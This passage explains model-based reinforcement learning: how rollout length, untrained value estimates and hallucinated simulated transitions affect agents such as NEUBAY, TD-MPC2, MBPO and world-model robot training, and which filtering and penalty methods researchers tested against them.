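The usual advice is to keep rollouts short so that prediction errors can't build up. Short rollouts, however, make the targets depend more on bootstrapping. If the agent updates every state along a rollout of $H$ steps, the value at the start comes to depend on

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^H Q(\hat s_H,\pi(\hat s_H))$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, discounting reduces the value estimate at the end of a rollout to 95% of its size after 5 steps, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. Longer rollouts therefore depend less on an untrained value estimate and more on the model's predicted rewards.

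*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026, first released in December 2025) tested this idea. Its agent, NEUBAY, does not penalize uncertainty. It trains 100 models, uses one of them for each rollout and stops the rollout when the models' predictions disagree too much. The limit on disagreement is a quantile of the models' disagreement on the dataset, so a lower quantile stops rollouts sooner.

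| Quantile used as the limit | Average score on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets |
|---|---|
| 100% (the largest disagreement in the data) | 80.1 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 |
| 99% | 45.1 |
| 90% | 22.5 |

In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts under the highest limit lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. With lower limits, performance often fell almost to zero while value estimates rose far above what the agent earned.

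These rollouts have no fixed length, so the definition of an edge-of-reach state doesn't strictly apply, but the stopping rule can have the same effect. If the agent can reach a state only through an uncertain step, that state appears only at the end of rollouts, so its value is used in targets but not updated.

Long rollouts don't always give the best results. The strongest method with explicit caution scored 83.6 on the same datasets, and adding a small uncertainty penalty left NEUBAY's average almost unchanged, at 80.4. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, NEUBAY scored 28.8, while the best other model-based method scored 64.9. Ni and colleagues attribute this to narrow data, rare rewards and contacts that are hard to model. They also needed to use layer normalisation inside the model, because without it the predicted states in one test diverged after about ten steps.

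Longer rollouts can bring diminishing returns even without model errors. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) cites experiments by Palenicek and colleagues with exact dynamics, in which extending the simulated part of the target helped less and less.

The usual advice to keep rollouts short is therefore incomplete. Short rollouts limit prediction errors, but they need some protection against a bad value estimate at the end, such as a penalty or a minimum over several networks. Longer rollouts need less of this protection but a more accurate model.

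### When the action is untrained

The value used in a target is trained only if both the next state and the action the agent assumes it will take there receive updates. Short rollouts can leave the next state without updates. Agents in the TD-MPC family can leave the assumed action without updates, even when every next state in their targets is real.

TD-MPC2, a widely used version, chooses each action by planning. It simulates many three-step action sequences, scores each by its predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the final state, and takes the first action of a sequence that scores well. Planning again for every target would take too long, so a policy network $\pi$ supplies the next action there:

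$$r+\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

The actions in the training data come from the planner. If the policy network would choose a different action in $s'$, the target uses the value of that action, which the agent may never have tried in such a state.

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy network earned over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a hopping robot with 4 action dimensions, 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61. In the harder tasks, the gap did not close with training.

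Acting in the environment can correct these agents' value errors, but the correction may come late because a planner's better choices can keep the agent away from the states it misjudges. In a small example from Lin and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead finds a reward of 10 and always takes it, so it never visits another end state whose value it overestimates. When it later starts from a different place, that overestimate leads it to choose badly. An agent that simply followed its value estimates would have gone to the overvalued state at once and corrected the error.

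Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, later used the same approach on another task, in which the dog has to run. They found a smaller gap, and by the end of training TD-MPC2 underestimated the values instead. They conclude that the mechanism may be more complex than systematic overestimation.

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead compared value estimates with the returns of the planner, which controls the agent. Where the planner gets higher returns than the policy network, this comparison makes the same estimate look less inflated. They still found high overestimation in dog-stand and four tasks from the Gym benchmark. TD-MPC2 did better without its planner in all five.

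They also added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts without planning. MR.Q's model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's, but planning worsened the agent's performance in all but one of the tasks where they compared model accuracy. Value overestimation rose in nearly every task and was lowest in the one task where performance improved. This suggests that whether planning helped depended more on value errors than on model errors.

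Lin and colleagues take one of two approaches to remedying this failure. They penalise the policy network for choosing actions that the planner would be unlikely to choose. This greatly reduced the overestimation and more than doubled the average return on a set of humanoid tasks. According to *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), a drawback is that the stored planner actions become outdated as training goes on, which can be expected to slow learning.

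Chang and colleagues instead take the minimum over ten value networks, as Sims and colleagues did, both in the targets and when the planner scores its sequences. This change and a few smaller ones raised MR.Q's average on the Gym tasks with planning from 0.67 to 1.54, slightly above the 1.46 it scored without planning. Going back to two networks lowered the Gym average by 0.63, but it lowered the average on the DeepMind Control Suite, where episodes don't end early and rewards are frequent, by only 0.04. Boyalakuntla and colleagues subtract a penalty from the planner's final value when the networks disagree. Together with two other changes, this raised the average return on a hard balancing task from 98 to 387, but the return on a hard sitting task fell from 821 to 635.

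Planning can fail even if both the model and the values are exact. Chang and colleagues describe a chain where, at each step, one of ten actions leads forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences of three actions has a 63% chance of finding one that avoids the dead end. With sequences of ten actions, the chance is about one in ten million. An agent that took the action with the highest value at each step, without searching, would reach the end of the chain.

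## Filtering, penalising and rejecting simulated transitions

In the five-cell corridor, the model is right about nine moves out of ten. If the agent could recognise the false prediction, it could ignore it and keep learning from the others. Several methods try to do this by judging each simulated transition. Most rely on the model's uncertainty, while one learns which predicted states the agent can reach.

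### Giving uncertain targets less weight

Stochastic ensemble value expansion, which Jacob Buckman and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes several targets for each real transition. The first bootstraps from the real next state. The others add one or more simulated steps and bootstrap from the state where those steps end. The agent trains several transition models, reward models and value networks, computes each target with every combination of them, and measures how much the results vary. If $T_i$ is the average target after $i$ simulated steps and $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance, the agent learns from the weighted average

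$$\frac{\sum_i T_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

Suppose the agent steps West from cell 2 to cell 1, where its policy would step West again. If the estimate for cell 1 is still the correct 0.6561, the target without simulation is 0.59. One simulated step takes the agent into the wall, and with $u=1$ the target becomes 0.81. If the variances of these two targets are 0.01 and 0.04, the false target gets 20% of the weight and the weighted average is 0.63. This is below the value of 0.729 for East, so the agent in cell 2 still heads for the goal.

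The variance is calculated across the value networks as well as the models. Even if every model predicts cell 0, value networks with different random starting weights will probably give it different values, so that target gets little weight. But if a designer initialises all the value networks to output 1, they give cell 0 the same value, so the variance is close to zero and the false target gets nearly all the weight.

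Kalweit and Boedecker (2017), cited by Aminmansour and colleagues, take a different approach and use the model only where uncertainty is high, as it is early in learning. In the corridor, this would gradually reduce the share of simulated updates, so with $u=1$ real bumps would eventually correct the agent's behaviour in cell 1.

### Why an ensemble can agree on a false step

An ensemble can agree and still be wrong. If $N$ models predict $f_1,\dots,f_N$, their average is $\bar f$ and the true outcome is $y$, their mean squared error splits into two parts:

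$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-y)^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-\bar f)^2+(\bar f-y)^2$$

The agent can compute the first part, the disagreement, without knowing $y$, but not the second part, the error that the models share.

Suppose five networks learn from data that contain no bumps into the west wall. Every recorded step West lowers the column by one, so all five learn to subtract one. From column 1, they might predict columns −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, when the agent would really stay in column 1. The variance of their predictions is only 0.0002, but each prediction is wrong by about 1. Designers usually make the networks differ by giving them different starting weights or different random samples of the data. Neither helps much here, because no sample contains a bump and every network learns the same simple rule. Disagreement is a better warning where the data fit many rules and each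 network extrapolates differently.

Networks can also share an error when the data do contain bumps. If each network can only subtract a constant, all five will subtract about 0.975 and agree closely. In 2020, Zaheer Abbas and colleagues argued that selective planning needs to detect errors like this, which come from a model's limited capacity. They used networks that predict a variance along with each outcome. Such a network could learn to predict a large variance in column 1, where it is always wrong by almost a full cell. Abbas and colleagues found that predicted variance and ensemble disagreement detect different errors, and recommended considering both. But if the data contain no bumps, both can miss the false step.

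### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

MOPO, an offline method that Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps uncertain transitions but makes them less attractive. It replaces the predicted reward $\hat r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,c(s,a)$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the largest uncertainty that any network in the ensemble predicts for its own output, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $u=1$, the false step West has a target of 0.9, so the penalty must exceed 0.244 to bring it below the 0.6561 for East.

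If the networks are as confident at the wall as elsewhere, every move gets the same penalty, which can make the wall more attractive. Suppose $u=0.7$, which is harmless without a penalty because West's target of 0.63 is below East's value of 0.656. If all updates use simulated transitions with a penalty of 0.02 each, West falls to 0.61 and East falls to 0.574. East falls further because its value includes a penalty for each of the five steps to the goal. The step into the wall adds only one penalty because no update ever changes the value behind the wall.

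Penalties of this kind can work well on offline benchmarks, as they did for MOBILE with learned models, but they discourage exploration, as does taking the minimum over several value networks.

### Using the model only to choose the next action

Van Hasselt and colleagues also discuss decision-time planning, which uses the model only to choose the agent's current action. Before each move, the agent simulates what could happen next and picks the action with the best predicted result. It learns its values only from real transitions.

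A false prediction then can't corrupt the values of real states. Suppose the corridor agent has learned correct values for the real cells and looks one step ahead. In cell 2, West leads to cell 1, which is worth 0.6561, so the agent goes East even with $u=10$, which misled the Dyna agent in all five cells. In cell 1, however, the agent compares $0.9u$ with 0.6561 and goes West if $u$ is above 0.729. An agent that searches $d$ steps ahead can be misled only in the $d$ cells nearest the wall.

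If the agent walks into the wall, the bump doesn't change its choice, because its estimate for West was already correct and the next search uses the same false prediction and the same $u$. The agent stays at the wall until it makes an exploratory move or the model learns from the bumps. The experiments with MR.Q suggested that searching can also make an agent perform worse by leading it to overestimated states. Decision-time planning therefore limits how far a hallucinated value spreads, but the agent may still act on it.

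### Learning which predicted states the agent can reach

Zhao and colleagues instead train a separate network, the feasibility evaluator, to judge whether the agent can reach a predicted state. Given a state $s$, an action $a$ and a proposed state $g$, it estimates the number of steps $D(s,a,g)$ that the agent will need to reach $g$. After a real transition from $s$ to $s'$, the estimate moves towards

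$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s' \text{ matches } g\\[2pt] \infty & \text{if the episode ends in } s' \text{ without a match}\\[2pt] 1+D(s',a',g) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy would take next.

Suppose the model proposes cell 0 as the result of stepping West from cell 1. When the agent takes that step, it stays in cell 1, so the proposed state doesn't match the real one. The new estimate is one more than the old estimate from the same cell, and since no step ever produces a match, the estimate keeps rising. If the model proposes cell 2 for a step East from cell 1, the first step produces a match and the estimate settles at 1.

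The network outputs a histogram, with one probability for each number of steps up to 16. A Dyna agent that simulates single steps needs only the first bar, which is the probability of arriving in exactly one step. If that probability is below 5%, the agent sets the error of that planning update to 0, so the update changes nothing. In the corridor, only real bumps would then affect the estimate for West, which would settle at the correct 0.59 whatever the value of $u$.

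Another advantage of the first bar is that the update rule trains it without bootstrapping. Its target is 1 if the real next state matches and 0 if it doesn't, so the test that protects the value estimates doesn't itself depend on bootstrapped estimates. The test also accepts the model's predictions at first, because an untrained network that spread its probability evenly over 16 bars would give the first one 6.25%, just above the limit.

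### Keeping the evaluator from the same mistake

The evaluator could easily fail in the same way as the value estimates. Agents that learn to reach goals often train with hindsight relabelling, which treats states they later reached as if those had been the goals. This makes good use of the data but supplies only states that the agent has reached. An evaluator trained this way would have no impossible states in its training data, so its estimate for the spot inside the wall could be anything.

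Zhao and colleagues solve this by pairing real transitions with states that the model proposes. The agent doesn't need labels for the impossible states, because their estimated distances rise as they repeatedly fail to match. Half of the training pairs use states from the same episode, a quarter use states from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter use the model's proposals.

The pairs from other episodes help with real states that the agent can no longer reach. Zhao and colleagues designed a grid game, SwordShieldMonster, in which the agent must collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster. The agent can't drop either item, so once it has the sword, it can't return to any state without the sword. Such a state may have an accurate value from earlier visits, but the planning target is still wrong if the model predicts it as the next state.

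### What rejection did for a Dyna agent

Jafferjee and colleagues had shown that a Dyna agent benefits when an oracle, which knows the true environment, rejects updates that bootstrap from hallucinated states. Zhao and colleagues replaced the oracle with their learned evaluator. They trained Dyna agents on 50 versions of SwordShieldMonster, each on a 12-by-12 grid, for 1.5 million real steps, using as many simulated transitions as real ones in the updates. Across 20 runs, the agents that rejected transitions below the 5% limit had value estimates closer to the optimal ones and performed significantly better on the training tasks than ordinary Dyna agents. The share of rejected updates levelled off as the model and the evaluator learned. Results were similar in a second grid game, which has no temporarily unreachable states.

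This result supports the view that false transitions harm Dyna agents, since the experiment changed only which simulated updates counted. It doesn't show how much of the harm came from untrained values, because the evaluator also rejects moves into ordinary, well-visited cells that the agent can't reach in one step.

In a game of chance, a real outcome with a probability of 3% would fall below the threshold, so planning would ignore it. The evaluator also needs data from attempts to move into the wall. If the agent has never tried to step West from cell 1, the evaluator must extrapolate from other moves, as the model does, and might accept the same false transition.

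The method also needs a way to decide whether two states match. That is easy in a grid but hard for agents that represent camera images as long lists of numbers. For DreamerV2, Zhao and colleagues treated two states as matching if their representations were close and the agent predicted similar values and rewards for them. When the evaluator rejected a state in a rollout, the agent cut the targets short before that state. In preliminary tests on Atari games with 100,000 real steps, the gain was negligible. Zhao and colleagues suspect that DreamerV2's representations hadn't stabilised by then, and they lacked the computing power for longer runs.

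The evaluator also helped agents that plan at decision time by choosing intermediate goals. In one of them, Skipper, about 3% of the proposed goals were impossible and about 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach. With the evaluator, Skipper pursued such goals less often and did better on new tasks. Another agent, LEAP, plans a sequence of goals, and one bad goal can ruin it. If 8% of proposals were bad and LEAP picked three at random, 22% of its plans would contain at least one bad goal. A search for the most promising plans could select bad goals even more often, because an impossible shortcut often looks best.

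### Dyna agents that fail for other reasons

Dyna agents can also fail for reasons other than hallucinated values. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) compared Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) with Soft Actor-Critic, the model-free method that MBPO builds on. MBPO adds simulated transitions, which by default make up 95% of each training batch. They ran both methods six times on each of 6 tasks from OpenAI Gym and 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, two collections that use the same physics engine and contain similar simulated robots.

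MBPO matched or outperformed Soft Actor-Critic on the Gym tasks. On six of the Control Suite tasks, it never improved on a random policy, although Soft Actor-Critic learned them with the same settings. Aligned Latent Models, a Dyna-style method with a different base algorithm, also failed on six tasks but learned well without its simulated data.

The models were much less accurate on the failing tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured prediction error as a percentage of the size of the correct output, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%. The error settled well below 25% on all the Gym tasks, but above 25% on the failing tasks, and above 100% on one of them, a one-legged hopping robot.

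When the exact simulator replaced the learned model on six Control Suite tasks, MBPO learned the tasks where it had previously failed completely, but on four of the six it still didn't consistently learn faster than Soft Actor-Critic. An exact model produces no hallucinated states, so they can't explain the remaining gap. Part of that gap may come from networks losing their ability to learn after many updates. Regularly resetting the policy and value networks helped MBPO on some tasks, but it also helped Soft Actor-Critic, which stayed ahead on most of them.

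The value estimates also differed from those in Borderworld. They were far too low on most of the failing tasks, but too high on the four-legged robot's tasks. The underestimation was much less severe with the exact model.

In a follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, the same researchers looked for the causes. They recorded real transitions from successful Soft Actor-Critic agents and gradually fed them to MBPO's model, so that a failing policy couldn't spoil the data. They compared a Gym walking task, where MBPO works, with the humanoid standing task, where it fails.

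One cause was the mismatch in scale between rewards and movements described earlier. The other was that the model predicted the change between states instead of the next state itself. Predicting changes is common and often works well, because most quantities change little in one step. But the model's predictions were far more uncertain on the humanoid task than on the walking task, and predicting the next state directly greatly reduced that uncertainty.

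| Model | Result on the seven failing tasks |
|---|---|
| Original | Close to random |
| Rewards and states rescaled | Modest improvement |
| Next state predicted directly | Close to random |
| Both changes | Better than Soft Actor-Critic on five |

The follow-up reports seven failing tasks, one more than the first paper. The repaired version kept MBPO's strong results on the Gym tasks. The two tasks still unsolved involve the hopping robot, whose touch sensor reading jumps when its foot meets the ground. MBPO's model predicts each quantity as a single bell curve, which fits such a jump poorly. Without the sensor, the repaired agent matched Soft Actor-Critic at standing but not at hopping.

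The same study tested whether uncertainty filters could have prevented the failure. M2AC keeps the five least uncertain of every ten simulated transitions and subtracts a small penalty from their rewards. MACURA rejects any transition whose uncertainty exceeds a limit and may reject them all. On the humanoid standing task, both methods stayed at the level of a random policy with the original model but learned once the researchers repaired it.

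The two filters' rules suggest why they failed. M2AC keeps half of the transitions even if all of them are wrong, and its penalty lowers rewards that were already too low. MACURA measures uncertainty only about the next state, so it can't detect a wrong reward. It also calculates its uncertainty limit from the model's own past uncertainty. In this test, the limit was five times the average 95th percentile of uncertainty across simulated transitions, so a model that was uncertain everywhere would raise its own limit. The researchers tested the filters on only one task and didn't tune them extensively, so other settings might do better.

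These results weaken the argument that a failing Dyna agent must be suffering from hallucinated values, since a reward error can cause a similar collapse. Some of the harm may still have come from false states, because correcting the rewards alone brought only modest gains and the second repair improved the predicted next states. Neither study measured the values of those states, so hallucinated values remain a possible part of the problem.

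### Imagined successes in robot training

A related problem arises when robots are trained inside video models. Their policies are often vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies usually learn first from human demonstrations. Further training on a real robot is slow, so some researchers continue it in a world model that generates video of what each movement would do. A second network takes the generated images as input and outputs a reward of 1 if the task seems complete.

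*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the generated video may show the gripper lifting an object that the real gripper would have missed. The reward network then classifies the attempt as a success, and the policy learns to repeat a movement that would fail in reality.

WoVR uses a training method called group relative policy optimisation, which involves no value estimates. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the method compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with those of the group:

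$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Actions from attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. If one of eight attempts appears to succeed, its $A_i$ is 2.47 and the others get −0.35. If five appear to succeed, each of those five gets 0.72. A false success therefore has the most influence on a hard task, where real successes are rare.

In an imagined success, such as those in WoVR, the reward itself is wrong. The corridor example involved a hallucinated value instead: the model predicted no reward for stepping into the wall, and the harm came from an untrained value estimate for the predicted state. WoVR uses no value estimates, so bootstrapping can't spread the false reward to other states, and starting values play no part. For the same reason, changing the direction of planning or taking the lowest of several value estimates would not help. The false reward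 still affects more than one action, because WoVR credits every action in the attempt up to the apparent success. A robot that also learned values from generated video could have both errors.

Jiang and colleagues reduce the problem in several ways. They keep the first camera image as a fixed reference so that the generated scene drifts less. They also start some of the simulated attempts from recorded moments shortly before the policy tends to fail, so the model has fewer steps in which to make errors. Halfway through, they retrain the world model on data from the improved policy. One experiment left out either the retraining or the starts near failure and measured success on two sets of ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

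| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% |
| World model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8% |
| World model trained on 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 original and 1,000 new attempts, always starting from the beginning | 79.7% |
| Full method | 82.5% |

Before the retraining, the success rate in the world model could keep rising while the success rate in the actual benchmark lagged behind. The gap was smaller afterwards. The full method also raised the success rate from 51.1% to 80.0% on three tasks with a real Franka arm, and from 15.5% to 28.9% on three tasks with a less precise arm.

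Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, add a network that estimates how unreliable each eight-frame piece of generated video is. They train it by comparing generated frames with what the camera really recorded after the same movements. Its score $H$ lies between 0 and 1, and the reward becomes

$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)R$$

With $\alpha=0.3$ and $H=0.8$, an imagined success earns 0.76 instead of 1.

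The comparison within the group can cancel this penalty. If only one of eight attempts earns a reward, its $A_i$ is 2.47 whether the reward is 1 or 0.76, because its distance from the group mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. The penalty works only when the group also contains a more reliable success. If a second attempt succeeds with $H=0.1$, the doubtful attempt's $A_i$ falls from 1.62 to 1.34 and the reliable one's rises to 1.86. The method therefore protects least on hard tasks, where successes are rare and a false one does the most damage.

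The detector did well in a small test in which people labelled 50 pieces of video, 18 of them as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one faithful piece, it gave the hallucinated piece the higher score about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality told them apart correctly only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture did not indicate a correct prediction.

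On three sets of LIBERO tasks, Chen and colleagues raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%. A version of WoVR without retraining reached 60.9%. On one of the three sets, their method scored 61.6% with the standard penalty, below that version's 64.0%, but 66.2% with a stronger penalty. On a real G1 robot, it succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the policy before reinforcement learning. With so few trials, these differences could be due to chance.
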